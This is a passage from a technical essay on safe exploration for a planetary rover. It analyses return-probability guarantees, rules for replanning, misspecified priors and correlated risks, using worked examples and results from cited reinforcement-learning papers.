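| Constraint at 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| Average environment without penalty, at 0.98 | As poor as with no constraint | 2.55 ± 0.42 |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

The unconstrained rover quickly got stuck in a crater. Even the strictest constraint allowed more than twice as much learning as no constraint, and the loosest allowed eleven times as much. The fourth row is the best evidence that the penalty is needed.

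Planning under the constraint took roughly three to seven times as long as planning without it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* says that solving a large linear program at every step is demanding even for small problems, and 15,000 steps at 5.86 seconds each add up to about a day. But the rover Moldovan and Abbeel have in mind covers about 20 m in the 16.6 minutes a signal takes, so on comparable hardware it would spend about 1 per cent of its time planning.

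These experiments don't show whether 98 per cent of rovers could return under a 98 per cent requirement. Moldovan and Abbeel report how much the explorers learned but not how often they could have returned, and they give only one entropy figure for each level on Mars. The 0.70 planner was allowed to strand itself in 30 per cent of cases, and its high score may be partly due to luck.

They also don't deliberately test a wrong belief. In the grid worlds, the belief treats the heights as independent and uniform from 1 to 5, and the maps are also random, presumably drawn from the same distribution. Moldovan and Abbeel don't explain whether the belief allows for walls, so it may be wrong about those.

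On Mars, the prior comes from orbital measurements by the HiRISE camera, accurate to about a quarter of a metre. The expected height of each square is a smoothed version of these measurements, and the variance comes from the differences between the measured and smoothed heights, plus an allowance for measurement error. Moldovan and Abbeel do not specify which heights the simulated rover actually drives over. If they used the HiRISE heights, the prior's mean is a smoothed copy of the true terrain and its variance is fitted to the smoothing errors. The main mismatch is then that these errors may be correlated between neighbouring squares, while the prior treats them as independent. If they drew the heights from the prior, the prior exactly matches the distribution that generated the terrain. Either way, the belief is roughly right by construction, so testing the prior requires terrain that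 was not used to build it.

### Replanning can renew the allowance

The guarantee covers a pair of policies chosen at the start, but the rover replaces that pair after every move. Moldovan and Abbeel's Algorithm 1 also resets the home state each time, so to get back to the lander, the rover must be able to return to each earlier home state in turn. Suppose there are fifty plans, each with the maximum allowed 2 per cent chance that its return fails, given that the returns for the earlier plans succeed. The rover can then get back to the lander with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent.

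Keeping the lander as home does not solve this on its own. A rover might face fifty patches of dust in a row, each hiding a pit with probability 0.02 independently of the others, with a planner that computes return probabilities exactly. The planner may send the rover across the first patch, since a return probability of 0.98 meets the requirement. If the rover gets across, the way back is known to be clear, so its return probability rises to 1 and the planner can take another 2 per cent risk on the second patch. Every plan meets the requirement when it is made, yet only about 36 per cent of rovers would survive all fifty patches. The penalty would make Algorithm 1 reject these patches, but it would accept smaller risks, which add up in the same way.

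If a single event makes every return guarantee in a sequence true, the risk of failure doesn't grow with the number of guarantees. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, visits a new state only if a safe path leads from it back to the previous safe set, and so eventually to the starting set. All these paths are safe if the algorithm's confidence intervals contain the true safety values throughout. However, SafeMDP assumes known, deterministic dynamics. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* that safe exploration methods often ignore the randomness a robot meets in unfamiliar surroundings. In *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the dynamics are known. Their agent aims optimistically for informative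 states but stays pessimistic about safety, and it keeps learning even when it doesn't reach those states.

### When to accept a new plan

The belief-relative guarantee still holds after replanning if a new policy pair replaces the old one only when its return probability under the current posterior is at least as high as the old pair's. The home state must also stay fixed, and the recall must be memoryless, meaning that it has the same probability at every step.

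To see why, let Rₜ be the posterior probability at step t that the current pair brings the rover home.

1. If the rover keeps its pair, the average of Rₜ₊₁ over everything it might observe next is exactly Rₜ. This is the law of iterated expectations: good news raises the probability and bad news lowers it, but on average the belief does not expect to change its mind.
2. If the rover switches pairs at step t + 1, the rule ensures that Rₜ₊₁ does not fall as a result.
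3. The average of Rₜ therefore never decreases. At the end of the trip it is the probability that the rover has returned, so this is at least R₀, which is at least 1 − delta.

Suppose the first plan has a return probability of 0.98 and the rover is about to photograph a slope. With probability 0.9 the photograph shows an easy slope and the return probability rises to 1. With probability 0.1 it shows a doubtful slope and the return probability falls to 0.8. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. If the planner applies the 0.98 requirement afresh after the photograph, it may respond to an easy slope by switching to a riskier plan with a return probability of 0.98. The rule forbids this because it would reduce the overall return probability to 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.962.

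After the bad photograph, a fixed requirement of 0.98 may leave the planner with no acceptable plan. The rule always leaves at least one, because the old pair satisfies it. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility, and they have other ways to get it. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene, 2025) relaxes the constraints when bad luck makes them impossible to meet. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (Bartos, Didier and colleagues, 2025) updates the probabilistic constraints at every step to reflect the information now available to the controller, and still proves a guarantee for the whole run. Both papers deal with linear systems with random disturbances.

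The rule can be stricter than necessary. If turning back after the bad photograph would bring the rover home for certain, the designer could allow a 2.2 per cent risk after the good one, and the overall chance of return would still be 0.9 × 0.978 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.98. But the rover must adopt this as a single plan before it takes the photograph. Afterwards, the rule does not allow the added risk, because 0.978 is less than 1.

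The rule can also be too lenient late in a trip. If a plan leads into a trap at step 500 and the call has not come by step 499, the old pair is worth almost nothing, so nearly any replacement passes. The rule sets only a minimum, and a planner that finds a much safer pair should switch to that pair.

The comparison needs accurate probabilities for both pairs. The bounds from Theorem 2 are not enough, because a new pair can have a higher lower bound than the old one and still be less safe. It is better to test both pairs on the same sampled environments and allow some margin for sampling error. The proof also averages over observations using their probabilities under the belief. If unfavorable observations are more likely in the true environment than under the belief, the average of Rₜ can fall.

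*Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) proves a more general version for controllers with known dynamics, such as a drone avoiding no-fly zones. Each new plan must keep at least a set fraction of the old plan's remaining probability of safety, and the guarantee for the whole mission is the initial probability multiplied by these fractions. The rule above sets every fraction to 1. In the paper's example, an initial probability of 0.98 and ten replans at a fraction of 0.99 guarantee 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.886. In 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88 per cent succeeded, because the sampling method chose much safer plans than the guarantee required.

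Their plans always run to the end of the mission, so they get shorter as it goes on. A rover with a fixed recall step should plan the same way. If it made a new full-length plan each time it replanned, it would keep postponing the recall, and the first step of the proof would fail.

### Splitting delta over time

A cruder approach is to divide delta among the replans in advance. With delta = 0.02 and fifty replans, each replan may add at most 0.0004 to the failure probability. The total stays within 0.02 even if the risks are correlated, because the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the individual failure probabilities (Boole's inequality). If the number of replans is unknown, the designer can, for example, start with a share of 0.01 and halve it at each replan, so that the shares never add up to more than 0.02.

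Dividing the allowance into equal shares wastes most of it, because a replan that takes no risk still uses up a share. In the example with fifty patches of dust, a rover with equal shares never crosses a patch, since each crossing carries a 0.02 risk of not getting home and the share is 0.0004. Under the acceptance rule, a rover whose first plan includes one crossing makes it and then takes no further risks, so it gets home with probability 0.98.

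The waste grows with the length of the mission. Wang and Gros point out that the requirement at each step soon approaches certainty, and that methods that choose unequal shares take a lot of computation and are still too cautious. Dividing 0.02 equally over the 15,000 steps of the Mars simulation gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per step, barely more than the 10⁻⁶ precision to which Moldovan and Abbeel limited their solver.

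## What the belief's probability says about the real environment

Suppose the planning has gone as intended, and the rover's probability of failing to return, averaged over its posterior, is at most delta. It is easy to confuse two statements about what has been achieved:

- Given these data, most of the environments the agent considers possible let it return.
- Given this environment, most of the data sets the agent might have collected would lead it to policies that bring it home.

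A belief-relative guarantee supports the statement about environments. An engineer used to confidence levels will tend to hear the one about data sets.

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, distinguish the Bayesian and frequentist readings by which quantity is random. The Bayesian reading treats the true transition probabilities as random and the data as fixed, while the frequentist reading does the reverse. The paper proves a lower bound on a policy's total reward in both forms, and the two theorems look almost identical except for what they condition on.

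A small example shows how the two readings differ. Suppose the rover assigns probability 0.04 to a trap world, where it can never get back up from the crater floor, and 0.96 to an open world, where it always gets back. Before driving down, it photographs the slope. The photograph shows a suspicious shadow 50 per cent of the time in the trap world and 5 per cent of the time in the open world. Delta is 0.05.

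If there is no shadow, the probability of the trap world falls to 0.02/0.932, or about 0.021, and the rover drives down. If there is a shadow, the probability rises to 0.02/0.068, or about 0.29, and the rover stays at home. The rover therefore meets its requirement whatever the photograph shows. But in the trap world half of all photographs show no shadow, so eta, the probability that the data mislead, is 0.5 there, and the rover strands itself half of the time.

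The reverse can also happen. Suppose nine in ten craters in a region are traps, and a better camera misses 4 per cent of the traps and never shows a shadow in an open crater. In either kind of crater, at most 4 per cent of photographs lead to a lost rover. But once the rover has a clear photograph, the probability that the crater is a trap is 0.036/0.136, or about 26 per cent. Quoting the 4 per cent to the operator at that point would badly understate the risk.

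### The failure rate across many environments

Delta is an upper bound on a real failure rate if the environments are drawn from the prior and the agent's inference is exact. The argument has three steps.

1. Draw an environment from the prior, then draw data from that environment. By Bayes' rule, this gives the same joint distribution as drawing the data first and then drawing the environment from the posterior.
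2. Fix the data. This also fixes the policies, because the planner computed them from the data, and their failure probability averaged over the posterior is at most delta.
3. Average over the data. An average of numbers that are all at most delta is at most delta.

Because of step 2, it doesn't matter that the planner chose the policies after seeing the data, or that it compared thousands of candidates first. (Testing many pairs on a finite set of samples did matter, because the test only estimates the posterior average.) It also doesn't matter how the agent chose what to observe. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, also use the fact that the posterior does not depend on the algorithm that picked the actions once the actions and observations are known.

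If an operator sends rovers to 1,000 craters that match the prior, about 40 are traps. Twenty of these show a shadow, and the operator loses a rover in each of the other twenty. The rovers drive down in 932 craters, so about 2.1 per cent of descents fail, well within the allowed 5 per cent.

The procedure loses the rover 2 per cent of the time overall, so an operator with a thousand craters can plan for twenty losses. But any single crater is either an open world, where the procedure never loses the rover, or a trap world, where it loses the rover half of the time, so the 2 per cent rate is not the actual risk in either.

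The number of losses also varies by chance. If 100 independent missions each fail with probability 0.05, the chance of more than ten losses is about 1 per cent.

The population reading holds by construction when a designer generates the environments. Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces*, train neural networks to choose measurements, decide when to stop and give an answer that is accurate enough with probability at least 0.9. They draw the training tasks from the prior, so the prior is also the population. They acknowledge that the guarantee is an average over tasks, with no worst-case protection for a single one, and compare this to frequentist methods' dependence on parametric assumptions. The comparison is partly fair because both approaches can fail if the model is wrong, but only the Bayesian guarantee also depends on the right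 weights for the environments within the model.

A one-off site may have no obvious population. Delta is then a degree of belief, and how much to trust it depends on how well the prior has performed in tests.

### What the average allows in a single environment

By Markov's inequality, already used in the comparison with the two-level requirement, at most delta/b of the belief can be on environments with a failure probability above b. With delta = 0.05, up to half of the belief can be on environments where the rover fails more than one time in ten, and for b of 0.05 or less the limit gives no information. This is the worst case, and tests on sampled environments can show how much of the belief is actually on such environments.

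A second bound concerns the true environment itself. Suppose it has posterior probability w and failure probability f. It contributes w × f to the average, and no other contribution is negative, so w × f ≤ delta and

f ≤ delta/w.

| Posterior probability w of the true environment | Bound on f, delta = 0.05 | Bound on f, delta = 0.01 | Bound on f, delta = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
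| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | None | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | None | None | 0.20 |

When w is delta or less, the bound is 1 or more, so it doesn't limit the probability of failure in the real environment. For example, if the rover doesn't have the camera and the trap world has w = 0.04, a policy that drives straight to the crater floor and is certain to fail in the trap world has an average failure probability of 0.04. This policy meets a requirement of delta = 0.05, so the guarantee doesn't protect the rover if it is actually in the trap world.

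*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same weakness with a committee whose members all have theories that fit the data. One member's theory is right, but nobody knows whose, and the others can outvote that member on whether an action is harmful.

To keep the probability of failure in an environment of weight w at or below f, the designer can set delta to w × f. For the trap world, which has weight 0.04, a limit of 5 per cent gives a delta of 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002. Applying the same limit to each of 1,000 equally likely environments would need a delta of 0.00005. When delta has to be that small, it makes more sense to impose the requirement on each environment directly.

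The bound also links the two readings, because the failure probability in an environment with prior probability w, averaged over both data and chance, is at most delta/w. In the camera example, the overall failure rate is 0.02 and the trap world has prior probability 0.04, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the rover's actual failure rate in that world.

More data can raise w. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior probability of the true theory tends to one if the list of theories is finite or countable, the prior gives the true theory some weight, each theory predicts a different distribution of observations, and the observations are independent draws from the true distribution. They also show that the result can fail without independence. Even with more data, an exploring rover may be unable to tell two worlds apart. If the worlds differ only on the crater floor, everything the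 rover sees from the rim has the same probability in both, so those observations don't change the worlds' relative weights.

For the same reason, a "grain of truth" in the prior is not enough. Simchowitz and colleagues use this informal term for a tiny positive probability on the true environment, which is enough in very long problems because Bayesian algorithms should eventually find the best policy. They argue that we can conclude little from it over short horizons, such as when a news site has only a few chances to recommend an article before the reader leaves. A rover above a trap has only one chance, even on a long mission.

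### Beliefs over a continuum of environments

When the unknowns are slide probabilities or terrain heights, each individual environment usually has posterior probability zero, so the bound delta/w is useless. The designer can use a neighbourhood of the true environment instead.

Let N be a set of environments in which the failure probability is at least f − ε, where f is the true failure probability, and let W be the posterior probability of N. These environments alone contribute at least W × (f − ε) to the average. Therefore

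f ≤ ε + delta/W.

With delta = 0.01, W = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the failure probability in the true environment is at most 0.04.

This is useful only if environments close to the truth have similar failure probabilities. A time limit helps ensure this. If the whole trip takes at most H steps and two environments' transition probabilities differ by at most x in total variation at every step, their failure probabilities differ by at most H × x. (The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event.) With H = 200 and x = 0.0001, this gives the ε of 0.02 used above.

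Without a time limit, the approach can fail. A rover might have probability 0.0001 of climbing out of a crater on each attempt in one environment, and probability 0 in another. The two environments are almost identical, but the rover's probability of eventually returning is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. With a limit of 200 attempts, these probabilities are about 0.02 and 0.

Closeness also has to be measured in transition probabilities, not heights. On the simulated Martian terrain, the rover could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees between squares 20 metres apart, so a move up a 4.99-degree slope becomes impossible if the height difference grows by one centimetre.

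W still depends on the unknown true environment. Bengio and colleagues explain that their proof fails for uncountable sets of theories, and they point instead to results on how the posterior concentrates near the truth. For smooth parametric families, under suitable conditions, the posterior's spread around the true parameter shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, and W tends to one. The conditions require every parameter to affect what the agent observes, so they don't hold if a parameter matters only on a crater floor the agent hasn't visited.

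Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They learn a posterior from a fixed log of transitions in one real environment and measure its prediction error by the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the posterior model and the true dynamics. This divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as the model's predictions get worse. They prove that this error bounds regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy, and that under standard regularity conditions regret falls as one over the square root of the number of transitions.

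Let K be the KL divergence between the real distribution of everything that may happen on the rover's trip and the distribution predicted under the belief. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event, including failing to return, differs between the two by at most √(K/2). So if the failure probability under the belief is at most delta, the true failure probability is at most delta + √(K/2).

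With K = 0.005, the added term is 0.05. Reducing it to 0.01 would require K = 0.0002. Lowering delta does not change this term. K is infinite if the real trip can include something that has probability zero under the belief.

In tests on simulated robots, Fellows and colleagues found that realised reward stayed within the range predicted under the posterior once they calibrated their error measure. This is encouraging for average reward, but a model that predicts it well can still be wrong about a rare trap.

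### When real environments come from another distribution

The population reading assumed that the prior matches the real mix of environments. The effect of a mismatch depends on the probability, in each environment, that the rover is lost when it runs its whole procedure: taking photographs, updating its belief with its own prior, planning, replanning and driving. This probability depends on the environment but not on how common such environments are.

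Russo and colleagues use this to analyse a controller that they train under one prior and then freeze. If the real environments come from a different distribution, only the weights in the outer average change. Their bounds apply directly to return, as long as the whole procedure, including its replanning rule, has an average failure probability of at most delta under the prior.

The simplest bound adds the total variation distance between the prior and the real distribution:

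real failure rate ≤ delta + TV.

It holds because failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the average of such a quantity can change by at most the total variation distance. If no set of environments is more than C times as common in reality as under the prior, there is also a multiplicative bound:

real failure rate ≤ C × delta.

To derive the bound, we multiply each environment's contribution to the prior average by the ratio of its real frequency to its prior probability. The results sum to the average under the real frequencies. Each ratio is at most C, so this average is at most C times the prior average.

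A third bound adds √(χ² × delta), where χ² is the average of (ratio − 1)² under the prior. It lets a few environments have high ratios if they are rare enough.

Suppose traps make up 10 per cent of real craters instead of 4 per cent. Then TV = 0.06, C = 0.10/0.04 = 2.5 and χ² is about 0.094.

| Failure rate under the prior | delta + TV | C × delta | delta + √(χ² × delta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.125 | 0.119 |
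| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.063 |
| 0.002 | 0.062 | 0.005 | 0.016 |

The rover with the camera has a failure rate of 0.02 under the prior. Of 1,000 real craters, 100 are traps, and the rover is lost in 50 of them. Its real failure rate is therefore 0.05, which equals the bound from C.

The multiplicative bound is much tighter when delta is small. With the additive bound, a designer who cuts delta from 0.05 to 0.002 still has to allow for a real failure rate above 6 per cent. But if reality contains even one kind of environment that the prior rules out, C is infinite and the multiplicative bound guarantees nothing, while TV grows only by about that kind's share. If 1 per cent of real craters contain a trap missing from the model, and the prior otherwise has the right proportions, the real failure rate is at most delta + 0.01.

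Russo and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't require a detailed comparison of the two distributions. If the failure probability is at most b in a share g of real environments, the success rate is at least (1 − b) × g. They think this is often the best explanation of why a controller still works after a shift. In the rover example, the failure probability is zero in open craters, which make up 90 per cent of the real population. The bound therefore guarantees that at least 90 per cent of rovers return, compared with an actual return rate of 95 per cent.

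Controllers trained to be right with probability 0.90 under a uniform prior were frozen and then tested on targets with other distributions. In one task, the controller had to locate a point in 20 dimensions from noisy yes-or-no answers. Moving the targets towards the edges of the range lowered one version's accuracy to 0.612, while two others stayed above 0.83 throughout. Concentrating the targets in the middle gave the first version an accuracy of up to 0.943. In another task, where symmetry makes every target equally hard, accuracy varied by less than 0.04 across all the shifts tested.

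The shift that produced the 0.612 was extreme. Its density ratio is unbounded, and its total variation distance from the uniform prior is about 0.72 even in one dimension, so the additive bound would allow failure rates up to at least 0.82. The observed rate was about 0.39. The bounds can be very pessimistic because they cover the worst case, in which the shift favours exactly the environments where the controller does worst.

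That assumption is more realistic for return. Traps are the environments where rovers fail, so a shift towards traps makes failure more likely. A designer should worry more about whether the prior understates the share of traps than about the overall distance between the prior and reality.

### Acting on a wrong prior

Simchowitz and colleagues ask how much worse an agent does with a wrong prior than with the right one. They draw environments from the right prior and compare an agent that has the wrong prior with one that has the right prior over H steps. Their main example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws one environment from its posterior and takes the action that would be best there.

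If the total variation distance between the two priors is ε and average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected total rewards differ by at most 2H²ε. For some priors the loss does grow in proportion to H²ε, so the bound cannot be improved in general by more than a constant factor.

The proof first shows that the distance between the posteriors from the right and wrong priors is at most 2ε when averaged over the data, though it can be much larger for particular data. Suppose the rover believes that 4 per cent of craters are traps and the real share is 10 per cent. The priors are 0.06 apart, so the limit on the average distance is 0.12. After a photograph with a shadow, the two posterior probabilities of a trap are 0.29 and 0.53, a gap of about 0.23. Averaged over photographs, the gap is about 0.05.

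After seeing a clear photograph, the rover computes a failure probability of 2.1 per cent, but the real probability is 5.5 per cent. The posterior guarantee at delta = 0.05 is therefore false for these missions, although the failure rate over all missions, including those where the rover stays at home, is exactly 5 per cent.

The paper extends its results from choices among fixed options to Markov decision processes, where the posterior gap may change the agent's action at every step. For Thompson sampling, these changes over H steps shift the probability of any event in the whole run, including getting home, by at most 2Hε. The reward bound has a second factor of H because it adds up rewards. The bound for return doesn't need that factor, since the agent either gets home or doesn't.

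The remaining factor of H can be real. In one of the authors' examples, an option is worthless under the right prior but has a small chance of being the best under the wrong one, and trying the other option reveals nothing about it. For the rover, suppose the crater floor is certain to be a trap, but the wrong prior gives probability 0.01 to a floor that is rich in minerals and easy to leave. A Thompson-sampling rover that replans 100 times at home has probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, of sampling the rich floor at least once and then driving down. With the right prior, it would never drive down.

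This doesn't contradict the bound of delta + TV, which has no factor of H, because that bound compares the same procedure across two populations, while Simchowitz and colleagues compare two agents in one population. The Thompson-sampling rover also fails with probability about 0.63 under its own wrong prior, since that prior still assigns the trap a probability of 0.99. A designer who required delta = 0.05 for the whole mission would therefore have rejected the procedure before launch.

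The results of Simchowitz and colleagues also apply only to agents whose action probabilities change in proportion to small changes in the posterior. They point out that an agent that takes an action whenever its prior gives that action any chance of being best is not robust in this sense. A planner with a hard return constraint, such as Moldovan and Abbeel's, is not robust in this sense either. With delta = 0.05 and a certain loss in the trap world, an exact planner lets the rover drive down if the probability of a trap is 0.049 and keeps it at home if the probability is 0.051. If the correct probability is 0.051 and the rover believes 0.049, the error of 0.002 completely changes what it explores but puts its failure rate only 0.001 above the allowed 0.05.

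## Choosing the prior and testing it

An error of 0.002 in the probability of a trap can lead the rover to drive into a crater it should have avoided. A prior can be wrong by far more than that even when it gives the true environment some probability. Data could correct a prior that gives the true environment too little probability, but an agent that avoids danger may never collect them. If the prior gives the true environment zero probability, no data can correct it.

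### A fatal move with the wrong probability

Suppose a certain kind of move destroys the rover with an unknown probability p, the same each time, and the designer gives p a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 0.01. Under this belief, the rover survives five such moves with probability

99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 × 102/103 × 103/104 = 99/104,

or about 95.2 per cent. Each factor is the probability of surviving the next move after surviving the earlier ones. The failure probability is 4.8 per cent, so a planner with delta = 0.05 accepts the five moves. If p is really 0.1, the rover is lost with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

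The prior allows p to be 0.1 or higher, but with a probability of only 0.9⁹⁹, about 3 in 100,000. A uniform prior becomes Beta(1, 99) after 98 safe moves and no fatal ones, so a designer who starts from Beta(1, 99) should have about that much evidence.

A rover can't detect the error from its own log. If one move in ten is fatal (p = 0.1), 59 per cent of rovers survive their first five moves. Each survivor then has a Beta(1, 104) belief and computes a slightly lower failure probability, 4.6 per cent, for the next five. Only losses raise the estimated risk, so somebody has to pool the records of a whole fleet. Even then, after eight losses in 80 moves, the mean of the pooled belief is only 0.05, half the true value.

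A Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior has the same mean as Beta(1, 99) and gives a similar failure probability for five moves, 4.2 per cent. But if the fleet's first move is fatal, the mean rises to 0.1, compared with only 0.02 under Beta(1, 99). The guarantee is almost the same with either prior, so the designer should also check how each responds to a loss.

Errors in the cautious direction are even harder to notice. If the prior greatly overstates p, the rover never makes the move, so no rover is lost and the only sign of the error is the ground left unexplored.

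### Two routes home that fail together

Suppose a rover can return from a plateau by either of two routes, each impassable with probability 10 per cent. If the blockages are independent, both routes are impassable with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so the rover can return with probability 99 per cent. If a single cause, such as drifting dust, closes either both routes or neither, the return probability is 90 per cent. If the blockages have correlation ρ, the failure probability is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, which is within a delta of 0.05 as long as ρ is no more than about 0.44.

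A designer who wrongly assumes independence may therefore expect to lose 10 rovers in 1,000 and actually lose 100. Checking the routes one at a time won't reveal the mistake, because each is impassable at one site in ten, just as the prior predicts.

The wrong correlation also distorts what the rover learns. Suppose it finds the first route impassable. If it believes the routes are independent, it still expects a 90 per cent chance of getting home by the second. But if the same cause determines whether both routes are passable, it has no way home. With the right belief, it would have inferred from the first route that the second was blocked too. Moldovan and Abbeel insist on correlated beliefs because they make such advance warnings possible.

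Even so, the prior in their own experiments makes the heights of the squares independent. Under this prior, a ridge that raises a whole row of squares and cuts off several routes at once could arise only by coincidence, so it gets far too little probability.

Their planner provides some protection against a wrong correlation, because the penalty σ ignores correlations between moves and the bound on the return probability holds whatever they are. If an attempt on an impassable route leaves the rover where it was, the penalty is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 per attempt, or 0.2 over an average of 1.11 attempts. The bound is therefore 0.8 whether or not the two routes share a cause. A designer who avoids the overly conservative penalty by testing policies on environments sampled from the belief loses this protection. The protection also weakens once the rover makes observations, because updating with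 the wrong correlation gives wrong probabilities for individual moves as well.

Independence is sometimes the more cautious assumption. If the rover must cross two stretches one after the other, each impassable with probability 10 per cent, it gets home with probability 81 per cent if they are independent and 90 per cent if a single cause blocks both. When the designer doesn't know the correlation, it makes sense to compute the return probability under both assumptions and use the lower figure.

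### An agent that bounds its risk under a Dirichlet belief

In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) ran the same cautious agent with three different priors and counted its failures. The agent can see which nearby states are unsafe but doesn't know exactly where its actions will take it. It keeps a separate Dirichlet belief for each state-action pair. The risk of an action is the probability of entering an unsafe state within m steps, assuming the agent then takes the actions it currently considers safest.

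At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It computes the risk from the mean transition probabilities and treats the result as the mean of its belief about the risk.
2. It approximates the variance V of that belief from the Dirichlet variances and covariances, using a first-order Taylor expansion to estimate how strongly each transition probability affects the risk.
3. It computes Φ = mean + √(V × C/(1 − C)) for a confidence level C. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with that mean and variance, the risk is at most Φ with probability at least C.
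4. It allows only actions whose Φ is within a set limit, and a second learner chooses among them to earn reward. If no action qualifies, the agent takes the one with the lowest mean risk.

C falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so in the end only the mean matters.

For a single move with a Beta(1, 99) belief about its risk, the standard deviation is about 0.0099, and C = 0.9 gives a Φ of about 0.04. The exact 90 per cent point of that distribution is 0.023, so the bound from Cantelli's inequality is cautious here. But if the true risk is 0.1, both figures are far too low. The inequality holds for any shape of belief, but it can't correct a wrong mean or variance, and the agent only approximates the belief's mean and variance here. The method also sets the covariance between different state-action pairs to zero, so it would treat the two routes home as independent.

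Mitta and colleagues prove that if the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, the estimated mean risk converges to the true risk and the error divided by √V approaches a standard normal distribution. In the limit, the prior therefore no longer matters and the estimated uncertainty is accurate. Assuming infinitely many visits is reasonable for a simulation that restarts after every failure, but a rover can't enter a trap infinitely often. The safety rule can also keep the agent from ever trying some actions, as Mitta and colleagues acknowledge.

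The main experiment uses a 20 × 20 grid with a slippery bridge. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.96 and otherwise in a random other direction. The agent looks two steps ahead. The priors give the intended outcome a Dirichlet parameter of 1, 12 or 96, and every other outcome a parameter of 1. With five actions, the mean probability of the intended outcome is 0.2, 0.75 or 0.96, and the last equals the true probability. The results are averages over ten agents.

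| Parameter for intended outcome | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| 96 | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| 96 | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary Q-learning with a penalty | None | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

With the uninformative prior, tightening the limit from 0.33 to 0.01 raised the failure rate from 11 to 28 per cent of episodes, so the stricter limit did not make up for the poor prior. Near danger, no action met the stricter limit, and the agent fell back on the one with the lowest mean risk. At first all actions looked equally risky, so it picked one at random. If that action turned out to be harmless, the agent then rated it safest and kept repeating it. In one run, it kept choosing to stay on the same square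 until it slipped off.

More surprisingly, at a limit of 0.01 the accurate prior led to 14.4 failures and the weaker one to 0.5. Mitta and colleagues explain that next to an unsafe square, the mean chance of slipping into it is 1 per cent under the accurate prior but 6.25 per cent under the weaker one, so the agent with the weaker prior overestimated the risk and kept further away. With a limit of 0.0033, the agent with the accurate prior was nearly as safe and crossed the bridge more often.

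The weaker prior's advantage also disappeared when the agent could move diagonally. With a limit of 0.01, it had 14.5 failures and only 17.6 crossings, while the prior with parameter 96 and a limit of 0.0033 had 2.2 failures and 430 crossings. A designer who wants a safety margin should therefore lower delta explicitly rather than build the margin into a pessimistic prior.

Even with the accurate prior and a 1 per cent limit, 2.9 per cent of episodes failed. The limit applies to each two-step look-ahead, and a crossing takes at least 22 steps.

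### Errors that experience does not correct

The prior's influence usually fades as data accumulates if the learner has no control over that data. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) points out that this influence can persist when the learner chooses its own actions, because the learner rarely tries actions that look bad under its prior.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, prove that such an error can last indefinitely. Their algorithm values each action by a weighted average of its estimated reward and the agent's uncertainty about it, with more weight on uncertainty when it is high. They prove that the algorithm learns nearly optimally for a broad class of priors when the uncertainty is suitably scaled. But they also prove that with a scaling factor of 1, for some environment and misspecified prior, the agent may stay below the best attainable reward by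 a fixed margin for an unbounded number of steps.

The proof uses two slot machines with different chances of paying out and the same Beta(a, a) prior for each. With a = 100, the value of each machine before the first pull is its variance, about 0.0012, so the agent picks one at random. If it picks the worse machine and wins nothing, its estimate of that machine's chance of paying out is still almost 0.5. Because the agent is now slightly less uncertain, this estimate gets a little weight, and the machine's value rises to about 0.0037. The untried machine stays at 0.0012, so the agent pulls the worse one again. If the worse machine pays out more than 5/16 of the time, making a large enough makes the chance of ever switching away from it arbitrarily small. The agent then pulls only the worse machine with probability close to one half.

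This prior gives some probability to every range of payout rates, and the agent could try the other machine at any time, so the failure doesn't come from a prior that rules out the true rates or from a mistake the agent can't undo. A larger bonus for uncertainty would make the agent explore more, but exploring is what puts a rover at risk.

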